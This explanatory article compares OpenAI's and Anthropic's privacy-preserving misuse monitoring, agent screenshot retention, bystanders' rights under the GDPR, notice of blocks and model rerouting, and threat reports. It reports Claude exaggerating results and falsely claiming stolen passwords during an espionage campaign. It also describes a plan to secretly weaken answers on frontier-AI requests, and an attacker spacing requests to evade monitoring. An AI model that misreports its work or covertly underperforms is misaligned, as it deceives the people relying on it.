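| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs sit | On the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned option, in encrypted storage at OpenAI | In the customer's Amazon or Google cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
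| What the software reads | Prompts and responses from related requests | Prompts and responses, possibly with the model's reasoning |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of the alert | An alert and other monitoring data, without the text |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm, its status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts |
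| Who reads the transcript | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer's security team |

If the administrator's employer qualifies for EFS, classifiers still check her request when it arrives. After Claude replies, the system moves the exchange to her employer's cloud storage and deletes the temporary copies. Anthropic's software later examines the stored exchanges together. Metz reports that it does this in occasional 15-minute scans, but in September Anthropic did not disclose the length of the period over which the software compares traffic. An attacker who spaced out his requests far enough might escape this comparison.

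Which company runs the scanner depends on the product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains that on Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs it and no data leaves that company's environment. If the scanner connects the administrator's server test with her later question about remote access, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither her prompts nor Claude's replies. Her employer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi advises teams on Anthropic's own platform to be ready to respond within seven calendar days.

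It is not clear how the team would read the transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly because the system saves them in a protected format. Anthropic may want to hide the records because they may include the model's reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model. The two accounts are consistent if the team uses the identifiers in the Safety Case to find the same exchanges in the employer's ordinary logs. An employer that kept no such logs might then receive an alert about a conversation that neither it nor Anthropic could read.

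Under OpenAI's design, the company may decide whether to act against an account using only the category and severity of an alert. A category such as "cyberattack" would look much the same whether an administrator was testing her own server or breaking into someone else's. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it will handle false positives. Customers can investigate with their own records and share them to appeal. A law firm flagged by mistake might therefore have to choose between losing access to the model and giving OpenAI the confidential text that the system was supposed to protect.

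Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the architecture entirely feasible. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he argues that verification is the hard part because the provider has only derived signals to work from, and that ZDR shifts investigation to the customer. Somebody there has to monitor the alerts, judge them and keep evidence. Large banks already employ people who can do this, but at the administrator's small firm, she might be the only person qualified to review her own alert.

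This arrangement also depends on the customer's honesty. If a company were running the attack itself, its security team could report that the flagged session was harmless, and Anthropic could not check the text. Anthropic would still have its copy of the alert, and repeated alerts might give it grounds to act. Checking who is eligible reduces this risk but keeps the most private option away from companies that Anthropic doesn't know well.

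### How complete is the privacy?

When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic claimed that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", as quoted by Willing. The claim is reasonable if privacy means Anthropic's employees cannot read the text. Anthropic and the cloud companies also promise not to use the data for training. This may be enough for a bank whose main concern was an outside reviewer.

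But EFS requires the customer to keep even unflagged exchanges for 30 days, during which a thief could steal them or a court could order their disclosure. Under ordinary ZDR, those exchanges disappear from the provider's servers after the reply. Anthropic's software also reads the content at least twice under EFS, once when the request arrives and again during a scan. Even without the text, Anthropic learns something sensitive from the alert, for example that somebody at a named bank may be trying to build a cyber weapon.

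In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a company has to select all three to get the arrangement Anthropic advertised. EFS doesn't cover uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. A customer that bought EFS because it was worried about agents could still have its hosted agents' transcripts stored on Anthropic's servers.

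Metz reports that OpenAI is also running an early trial of private inference, which would prevent the company from seeing prompts and responses even while its model processes them. This would go further than Private Safety Processing, which only keeps OpenAI's staff from seeing the content. OpenAI would still need a way to detect misuse in text it cannot see.

Both systems protect the company that signs the contract more than the person who types. Under EFS, what the administrator types is better protected from Anthropic's reviewers, but her colleagues may be able to read it more easily. Employment and data-protection law determine what her employer must tell her about this.

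Personal accounts get neither OpenAI's Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's EFS. Axios reports that OpenAI designed its system for eligible business and API customers, not for ChatGPT subscribers. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Price can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and expects the storage fees to be negligible. Customer-held monitoring requires someone other than the user to investigate alerts, and a consumer has no security team. If the provider sent the alert to the consumer instead, it might warn someone who was planning an attack.

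## What do agents record from the screen, and what about other people's data?

A consumer's agent session can contain private information about people who have no account with the provider. If the administrator asks an agent to sort her personal e-mail, it will read messages from her friends, her relatives and perhaps her doctor. These bystanders, people other than the user whose data appears in the session, have not accepted the provider's terms and have no privacy settings to change.

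### How an agent sees a page

When an agent uses a mouse and keyboard, software sends the model a new screenshot after each action to show the result. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* adds that screenshots help the model change course when it meets an error. A long task can therefore leave dozens of screenshots of the same few pages.

Some agents also read the text of a page directly. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company keeps no separate, complete record of what its programming agent does in Chrome and stores only what enters the model's context, such as page text, screenshots, tool calls and summaries. The stored data omits some technical detail but little private content, because the model has to read a page to work on it.

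Both methods capture more than the task needs. An agent looking for one invoice may record an inbox that shows the senders, subject lines and opening words of twenty other messages. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (November 2026 version) explains that everything visible in a tab Claude is working in becomes part of the conversation. Claude also takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, so it may record a page before the user has asked for anything.

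How much an agent can see depends on where it runs. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and doesn't have the user's open tabs or existing logins. A browser extension works inside the user's own browser, where they may already be signed in to their email and bank. OpenAI's extension can also read the user's browsing history, including from other devices, but it must get the user's permission each time. Anthropic's computer-use tool for developers collects screenshots of the display, which could include a colleague's message that pops up during the task.

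Agents can also read bystanders' messages without a screenshot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 20 August that ChatGPT could read and search a Mac user's iMessage and text conversations. Five days later, OpenAI let subscribers set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. If the administrator has set up such a task, a friend who e-mails the administrator unknowingly starts an agent session about that e-mail.

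### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users with browser tasks to its cloud browser, which *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes. The table compares these two tools with Claude in Chrome and with Computer History, an OpenAI feature that records activity on a Mac.

| | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | ChatGPT cloud browser | Computer History | Claude in Chrome |
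|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Screenshots of the active window in a remote browser | Website information used for the task | Clicks, typing, shortcuts and switches between apps | Screenshots of the tabs in use |
| Where the data stays | Conversation history at OpenAI | OpenAI refers users to their ChatGPT data controls | Raw events and finished memories on the user's Mac | Conversation history at Anthropic |
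| How long it lasts | Until deletion, then up to 90 days | No separate period | Raw events up to 48 hours; memories until deletion | Until deletion, then up to 30 days under Claude's general rule, with exceptions |
| Who may view it | Authorised staff and service providers, for four reasons | No separate list | Other programs on the Mac can open the memories; OpenAI processes the events on its servers | No separate list; Claude's general rules presumably apply |
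| When capture stops | When the user takes over the browser | OpenAI does not say | When the user pauses it, excludes an app or browses privately | Anthropic describes no takeover mode |

OpenAI lets people view ChatGPT agent content for the same four reasons as ordinary chats, ranging from investigating abuse to improving models. It stated explicitly that agent content includes screenshots. Of the four reasons, model improvement matters most to bystanders, because it allows quality review of sessions that no classifier has flagged. Only the user can opt out of this, even when the screenshots show other people's emails. OpenAI's Privacy Filter removes names and phone numbers from text, so it would not by itself remove them from a screenshot of an inbox.

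OpenAI described this choice in two incompatible ways on the same page. It said that it uses screenshots to improve models "if you've opted in", but also that people may view them for this purpose "unless you have opted out". The second description is more accurate for personal accounts, where the training setting is on by default.

When Claude in Chrome works on its own, an automated check examines each action for risk and for hidden malicious instructions. The check has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of that screenshot "in its record ...". Anthropic gives no retention period for the copy and doesn't say whether deleting the conversation removes it. The check runs in the side panel's default mode, so users may create these records without choosing to. The check protects users from an agent that a malicious web page has hijacked, but it can also leave a second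 copy of someone else's message that was on the screen.

A December 2025 version of Anthropic's page said that Claude "can't filter sensitive content out of what it sees". The November 2026 version omits this statement but still advises users to avoid sensitive sites. Anthropic may have added some filtering since, but it doesn't describe any, and the page no longer includes the clearest explanation of why the advice matters.

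Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for medical information, financial accounts, legal documents or "sites containing personal information of others". This advice is hard to follow because, taken literally, it rules out webmail and most social networks. OpenAI encourages some of these uses. When it let ChatGPT work on websites that need a login, it suggested asking ChatGPT to check the cost of X-rays and blood tests through an insurer's portal, or to find profiles of people who suit a job description, a task that consists almost entirely of collecting other people's data.

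Employers may see less of a session than the provider does. OpenAI's Compliance API gave companies their staff's ChatGPT agent conversations but not the individual actions on the virtual computer. A privacy officer checking those conversations would probably miss a client's medical record that appeared only on the agent's screen.

### Operator's 90 days

OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025. Shapiro (2025), in *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*, reports that the company could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that agents were new and that OpenAI wanted its teams to have time to "better understand and review potential abuse vectors".

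This is a reasonable argument for a new product, since investigators who recognise a new kind of fraud may need earlier sessions to see how it began. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published in July 2025 when the company built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT, said that OpenAI would use manual investigations to improve its automated detection. But the longer period applied to every deleted session, including those nobody had reason to suspect. The argument also gets weaker as the technology ages, and the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* still had the 90-day rule, 17 months after Operator's release.

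The 90-day period begins only when the user deletes the chat. If the user never deletes it, the screenshots stay in the conversation history indefinitely, and a bystander whose data appears in them has no way to start the 90-day period.

OpenAI still lists the 90-day rule for ChatGPT agent, so it presumably applies to old sessions. For the cloud browser, OpenAI publishes no separate period and says it handles website information according to the user's ChatGPT data-control settings. A user could reasonably conclude that the ordinary 30-day rule now applies. If so, OpenAI has shortened the period, but it has also replaced a specific promise about screenshots with a general reference to settings.

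OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, had much shorter retention periods for "browser memories", an optional feature that drew on the pages users visited. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's servers summarised each page, then deleted the page content immediately and the summary within seven days. OpenAI used filters to try to keep out medical records, bank details and government identity numbers, and users with recent Macs could have the summaries made on their own computers. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

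An agent has to see a button to click it, so it can't work from filtered summaries alone. But a provider could show the model the full page and then remove sensitive parts before storing the screenshot. This would protect bystanders, but investigators might later need the removed parts.

### What takeover mode protects

When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take control of the remote browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots during this takeover mode, which kept the user's password out of the record. Screenshots resumed once the user gave control back, so if they had logged in to their email, the next one could show their inbox.

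OpenAI's watch mode required the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as e-mail and banking, and the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This reduced the risk of an unwanted transfer or message, but the agent still took screenshots, so a friend's e-mail still entered the record.

For the cloud browser, OpenAI has replaced part of takeover mode with a secure sign-in form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, the model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Users can still take over the browser for other steps, but OpenAI no longer promises that screenshots stop when they do, so users can't tell whether it is safe to open a private message then.

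Anthropic offers similar protection through the password manager 1Password, which fills in login details without showing them to Claude. Both companies have put considerable work into hiding the user's credentials. Because credentials have a predictable form and place on the page, they are much easier for software to recognise than a bystander's secret, which can appear anywhere in ordinary prose.

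### Recording activity outside a task

A browser agent records the screen while it does a task. Computer History records the user's own activity so that ChatGPT can later answer questions such as which document she was reading yesterday. It replaced Chronicle, an experimental feature that took screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, while the feature was running, it deleted captures from the Mac after six hours and sent selected images to OpenAI's servers to create memories.

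9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that the new feature records events such as clicks, typing and switches between apps, but not screenshots or audio. It keeps the events on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers turn them into written memories, and the company says it doesn't keep the events afterwards or train on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* adds an exception for data the law requires OpenAI to keep.

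The record is detailed. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* cites tests by forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds. Kaspersky is a security company with a commercial interest in such risks, but the figure is plausible for a feature that logs typing.

Recording typing instead of screenshots should capture less of other people's data, since an e-mail that the user only reads leaves less in the record. But if she replies "I'm so sorry about the leukaemia", her reply reveals the diagnosis. Although OpenAI promises not to train on the recorded events, the reply may become part of a memory, which ChatGPT may bring into a later chat. The Next Web notes that the content of that chat may become training data, depending on the user's settings.

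OpenAI is unusually direct about other people's consent. Its *Using your computer and browser* tells users to pause Computer History during communications "unless the people involved have agreed". But someone who keeps her mail and work chat open all day would have to pause it constantly or exclude those apps. OpenAI gives her no way to ask her correspondents for consent, and they can't see whether she has paused Computer History. The same guide encourages users to take an "Appshot" (a screenshot of one window with its text) of a Slack thread and ask ChatGPT what the group decided, but it gives no similar warning about consent for Appshots.

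Computer History is off by default. OpenAI at first withheld it from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, then opened it to Pro subscribers there on 20 August, according to its release notes. European data-protection law is now directly relevant to how the feature handles other people's messages.

### A friend's diagnosis in a flagged screenshot

Suppose the administrator asks ChatGPT to archive old newsletters in her personal mailbox. She signs in, and the agent takes a screenshot of her inbox. The preview of one message shows that a friend has leukaemia and lists the doses of his opioid painkillers. A classifier mistakes this for drug dealing and flags the session, and a reviewer opens it.

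The administrator has received the general notice in OpenAI's privacy policy and help pages. She would also have learned that reviewers could see screenshots if she read the old ChatGPT agent page, but not if she read only the cloud browser page.

Nobody has told her friend about any of this. OpenAI addresses the instructions on its product pages to the user, and he may never have used ChatGPT. Anthropic warns more plainly that Claude may see "private information belonging to you or others", but it also addresses this warning to the user. Nobody has told the other people whose names and subject lines appear in the screenshot either, although their messages had nothing to do with the flag.

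The reviewer can clear the administrator within a minute and still have learned her friend's name and illness. She can delete the chat, though the provider may keep a flagged session for longer, but her friend can't delete anything. He is also unlikely to ask the provider for his data, because he doesn't know it has any.

### What the law requires for bystanders

Under the GDPR, the administrator herself probably owes her friend no notice. Article 2 exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", which normally includes sorting private mail. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a church volunteer had gone beyond household activity by publishing details of her colleagues on a website, including one's foot injury. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held the same for a home security camera that also filmed the street. The administrator would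 lose the exemption if she published what the agent found or used it for her job.

The provider can't rely on her exemption. According to Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A provider that scans a consumer's session for its own safety purposes decides why and how to use the data, which makes it a controller, the party with the main legal duties. If the administrator sorted a work mailbox, her employer would normally be the controller for the task itself and would have to inform clients and other correspondents.

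Article 14 covers personal data that a controller obtains from someone other than the person the data is about. The controller must identify itself to that person and explain what kinds of data it has, where it got them, why it uses them and what rights the person has. It must normally do so within a month. On a plain reading, this applies to the friend's diagnosis, which the provider got from the administrator's mailbox.

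The provider's best defence is the exception for cases where notifying people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agent may see thousands of names in a day, often without reliable contact details. To notify these people, the provider would have to identify them, which would mean studying their messages more closely than it does now. Article 11 supports this defence because it doesn't require a controller to collect extra data to identify people only so that it can comply with the GDPR.

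The defence is weaker once a reviewer has opened a flagged session, because few people are then involved and the friend's name and e-mail address may be on the reviewer's screen. But notifying him would reveal that the administrator uses an AI agent and that the provider investigated her account. In a real criminal case, it could warn an accomplice. Article 14 allows a controller to withhold notice that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, though withholding it would be hard to justify after a reviewer had cleared everyone involved.

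Even when the exception applies, the controller must protect the person's interests, including by making the information public. The most practical way to do this would be a public notice telling non-users that an agent may send their messages to the provider, that staff may read them, and how to object. A warning in the user's settings doesn't do this, because non-users have no reason to look there.

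Regulators have so far addressed agents in fairly general terms. In *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of agents they develop or deploy. The risks it lists include that agents may process more personal information than they need and may unintentionally use or infer sensitive data. In 2024, the office made enquiries about Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen.

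The friend's diagnosis raises a further problem because health information is special-category data. Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The administrator can't consent for her friend, and he hasn't made his illness public by writing to her. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a set of data together and even one item is sensitive, the prohibition covers the whole set, whatever the company intended. A screenshot of an inbox fits this description.

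Applied strictly, this ruling would make it very difficult for a provider to offer consumers any agent that reads e-mail. The provider could cite *GC and Others* (2019), a case from the same court about search engines, which also process sensitive data about people who never agreed to it. The court applied the prohibition within the limits of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant when someone asked for a link to be removed. But a search engine indexes pages that are already public, and a person can search for his own name and complain. The administrator's friend wrote a private message and can't search the provider's records for it, so he has a stronger claim to protection that doesn't depend on a request.

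## Are users told when a session is blocked or rerouted, or an account is closed?

Users need to know what a provider has done to their own sessions and accounts, as well as what its general policy allows. The administrator can learn from OpenAI's privacy policy that the company monitors content, but not whether a classifier flagged her server test last Tuesday. Without notice, she can't contest a mistake, and she may blame her code or her network for a problem the provider caused. Providers are most open about blocks. They are less consistent about telling users when they have been switched to another model, and they rarely promise to mention a flag that leads to no action.

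### Refusals and blocks

Users will usually notice a refusal, but they may not know whether the model refused because of its training or a separate classifier stopped the reply. For example, one of the messages OpenAI lists on a help page for Codex and its API reads only "This content can't be shown".

Developers get more specific information. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an undated page that covers GPT-6 Cyber, says that a request blocked for suspected cyber misuse returns the error code "cyber_policy". The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5, says that when a request is refused, the Claude API returns a category for the refusal. Both go to the developer's software. When the administrator uses another company's product built on Claude, she learns the reason only if that company displays it.

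When an agent's session is blocked, the user may have typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (a version from September 2026 or later) says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and data from connected services. If the administrator asks Claude to summarise the week's security bulletins and one contains attack code, that bulletin can trigger the block. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, but this won't help much if the trigger is in a document she hasn't read.

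### Three cases of rerouting

Rerouting means the provider sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. It is harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Codex, February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensitive or emotional topics | Suspected cyber misuse | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation |
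| Replacement | A reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Notice in the session | Only if the user asked | Missing from most versions of the app at first | Immediate |
| Way back to the chosen model | Automatic, once a message no longer triggered the switch | Identity verification, or waiting for OpenAI to lift the restriction | Manual, though the same request may trigger another switch |

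OpenAI announced the ChatGPT policy before applying it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

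Users still felt that the switch had been hidden from them. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, self-published by lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data showed prompts going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In his post, reproduced in Willison (2025), he wrote that the system switches models for individual messages and that ChatGPT will name the active model "when asked".

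This is weak notice, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The question is also a new message, so if it contains nothing emotional, the default model may answer it and correctly name itself. The user would then not learn that another model wrote the previous reply.

The Decoder points out that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers more than the acute distress mentioned in the September announcement. OpenAI had given distress only as an example, but a reader could easily have taken it as the limit. Paying subscribers, who could not turn the router off, objected most to losing their choice of model. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their own tolerance for risk.

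OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching models, since a person in crisis may need a more careful reply than their chosen model would give. A notice saying that they seemed distressed might have felt like a rebuke, but a small label with the new model's name would have told them about the switch without commenting on their state of mind.

### Codex users find the switch in their logs

OpenAI started switching GPT-5.3-Codex users to another model before most of them could see a notice about it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. *Cyber Safety*, an undated OpenAI page from about the time of the model's launch in February 2026, said that classifiers would send high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. At that point, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice when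 this happened. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other versions within days.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber described being switched to another model. On 12 February, they noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and that its work felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the server's response, which was accurate but not somewhere many people would look. They later reported that the switching had returned even after they verified their identity. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic, and one post isn't enough to tell whether it was right.

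By the end of April, Codex users were seeing a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which warned that responses might take longer. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a separate notice told users their model had been changed. It also collects complaints of false flags from GitHub, where Codex's developers track problems. One complaint came from a user who had been tidying an interface, and another from a user taking part in a machine-learning competition.

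According to Vaughan, repeated flags could move all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2. To get the stronger model back, users could verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme or wait for OpenAI to lift the restriction. A person flagged by mistake therefore had to give OpenAI more personal information or wait without the stronger model they had already paid for. OpenAI accepted that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests. Its newer message explains the trade-off more clearly, offering a retry with a faster model and warning that this model may be less capable.

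### Fable 5's visible and invisible limits

Anthropic made a more direct promise when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the three classifiers that could switch a request to Opus 4.8 and says that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

But Fable 5 had a fourth safeguard that the launch post did not describe. The original 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development, such as designing the systems used to train large models. The limits would "not be visible to the user", according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answer, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than hand the request to another model. *After backlash,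 Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original text ruled out a switch.

Limiting a model without telling users is worse for them than switching models without telling them. A developer who finds GPT-5.2 in a log at least knows which model did the work, but someone using the weakened Fable 5 would have seen the right model's name and might have concluded that a promising idea didn't work. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users had no way to tell whether they were affected.

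Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. They argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, wrote that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

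Anthropic apologised and changed the policy the next day. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly and cause fewer mistakes, and warned that the visible version might produce more false positives. Some users may therefore be told about interruptions but also have more of them. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop.

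Claude's current notice is much better than those in the ChatGPT and Codex cases. Claude displays a message about the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation instead. This option matters most for agents, because Claude otherwise stays on the weaker model, Opus, for the rest of the conversation. A user who leaves a long task running may return to find that Opus did most of it.

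Anthropic also charges users for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier AI development block before Claude has written anything, even when the block is a mistake. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these classifiers produce the fewest false positives.

### Flags that stay on file

A user may never learn of a flag if the provider neither blocks the request nor restricts the account. OpenAI writes on its content-moderation page, updated on 4 May 2026, that it "may notify" users when it takes enforcement action. If a reviewer dismisses a flag as low risk, OpenAI has no enforcement action to report. The Codex banner is an exception, because users who can keep working still learn from it that flags exist.

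Providers have a practical reason not to tell users about every flag. Most flags may be false, so announcing each one would alarm many innocent people and warn real attackers. But flags can affect later sessions. OpenAI says that whether a user sees its safety messages depends partly on recent account activity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the factors that help it refine its safeguards. If old flags are one of these signals, a mistaken flag from the administrator's server test could make a later block more likely. A provider could avoid most of the problem by telling users about flags that reviewers have cleared, since those users are not under suspicion and are unlikely to misuse the information.

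### Warnings and suspensions

A warning may not tell the user why the provider suspects a violation. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* (horiyuko157, undated), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber complained of receiving a warning without details after using Codex for ordinary web-page code. Another participant suggested that an automated system had misread the work, but said only a manual review could confirm this. The subscriber also complained about the review process, writing that OpenAI's "agent just said 'No'". The thread gives only the subscriber's side, but it illustrates how hard it is to appeal an accusation without particulars, since the user can only deny wrongdoing in general.

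OpenAI gives API customers more detail about suspensions. If suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily revoke access to the model. If the customer sends a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one end user from another, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

If the administrator's employer has built an internal assistant on OpenAI's API and never set up the codes, her server test could cut off every colleague's access to the model. Their only explanation might be an error message that the assistant doesn't display. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these limits and tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

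### Bans and appeals

OpenAI aims to ban users as soon as it decides they have committed a serious enough offence. In April 2026, it said most bans are directly between the company and the user and make clear that the user has crossed a line. This suggests that users normally hear about bans, but OpenAI makes no firm promise on its moderation page to explain the reasons.

OpenAI's two descriptions of appeals also differ. In April, it said it reviews them. On the moderation page, it says only that it "may reassess" a decision in light of new information from the user, and that it will reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. A user who has received no details may find it hard to supply new information. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices.

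Anthropic accepts appeals against disabled accounts through an online form. Google makes a stronger commitment on notice in its general terms of service of 22 May 2024. It promises that, where reasonably possible, it will warn users before it suspends or closes an account, explain why and give them a chance to fix the problem. It makes exceptions where a warning could cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation, and these could cover many of the cases that safety classifiers are meant to detect. A Google ban can cut users off from Gemini and from any mail, photos and files in the same account.

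OpenAI's moderation page gives no figures for bans, appeals or reversals, so readers can't tell how often the company corrects itself. A reversal rate alone wouldn't show how often bans are mistaken, because a low rate could mean that reviewers make few mistakes or that they rarely change their minds. It also leaves out innocent users who never appeal.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

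In the EU, notice does not depend entirely on the provider's choice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. A hosting service must give a statement of reasons when it suspends or closes an account, or withdraws all or part of the service, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include:

- the facts behind the decision and the rule that the user broke;
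- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision;
- how the user can challenge it.

The provider must send the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. Article 17 exempts deceptive bulk advertising and restrictions ordered by an authority. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users, but it must do so where Article 17 applies. The article doesn't cover a mere warning, so a user in the forum subscriber's position could not rely on it.

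Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them using automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. Small companies are largely exempt from these platform duties.

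AI services don't fit these categories exactly. ChatGPT and Claude resemble hosting services because they store conversations for their users, although the law was not written for generated replies. An API under zero data retention stores much less, so the case for calling it a hosting service is weaker. A private agent session doesn't reach the public, so on its own it is a weak basis for the right to complain. OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT and its public feeds resemble a platform much more. A user whose public chatbot OpenAI removes may therefore have clearer rights than one who loses an account over a private session.

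Rerouting is even harder to classify. When OpenAI moves an entire Codex account to a weaker model on suspicion of misuse, it is arguably withdrawing part of the service for a breach of its rules, and Article 17 would then require it to give the user reasons. Article 17 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's rerouting of emotional conversations, because a user in distress has broken no rule.

### What threat reports reveal afterwards

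Providers sometimes describe banned users' sessions in public reports on how criminals and governments misuse their models. These reports show how closely staff can read a session when they investigate it.

In its November 2025 report on an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that the human operators stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack. It also found that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. To establish this, investigators had to follow the sequence of actions and compare what Claude reported with what had happened, because a search for forbidden words would not have been enough.

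The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. The administrator would truthfully say much the same about her own server. This helps explain why a provider might not accept a user's stated purpose, and why a reviewer might check it by reading far beyond the flagged message.

OpenAI's June 2025 threat report is similarly detailed. OpenAI disclosed that the operators of a covert influence operation it linked to China had also used ChatGPT to write internal performance reviews of their work. The reviews were useful evidence of how the operation was organised, but they were office paperwork rather than propaganda, which suggests that investigators read widely in the accounts they examined.

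Such reports usually appear weeks or months after the bans. Providers choose which cases to publish, and they feature investigations that found violations. If staff read a user's sessions just as closely but cleared her, she would not appear in the reports and might never be told about the review.

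## When do providers report users to the police, and what have they said about it?

The police can get a user's sessions from a provider by serving a legal demand, by requesting data in an emergency without one, or through a referral the provider makes on its own initiative. OpenAI has published detailed rules for legal demands and emergency requests. It has written much less about referrals, although a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 led it to disclose more.

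### Legal demands, emergency requests and referrals

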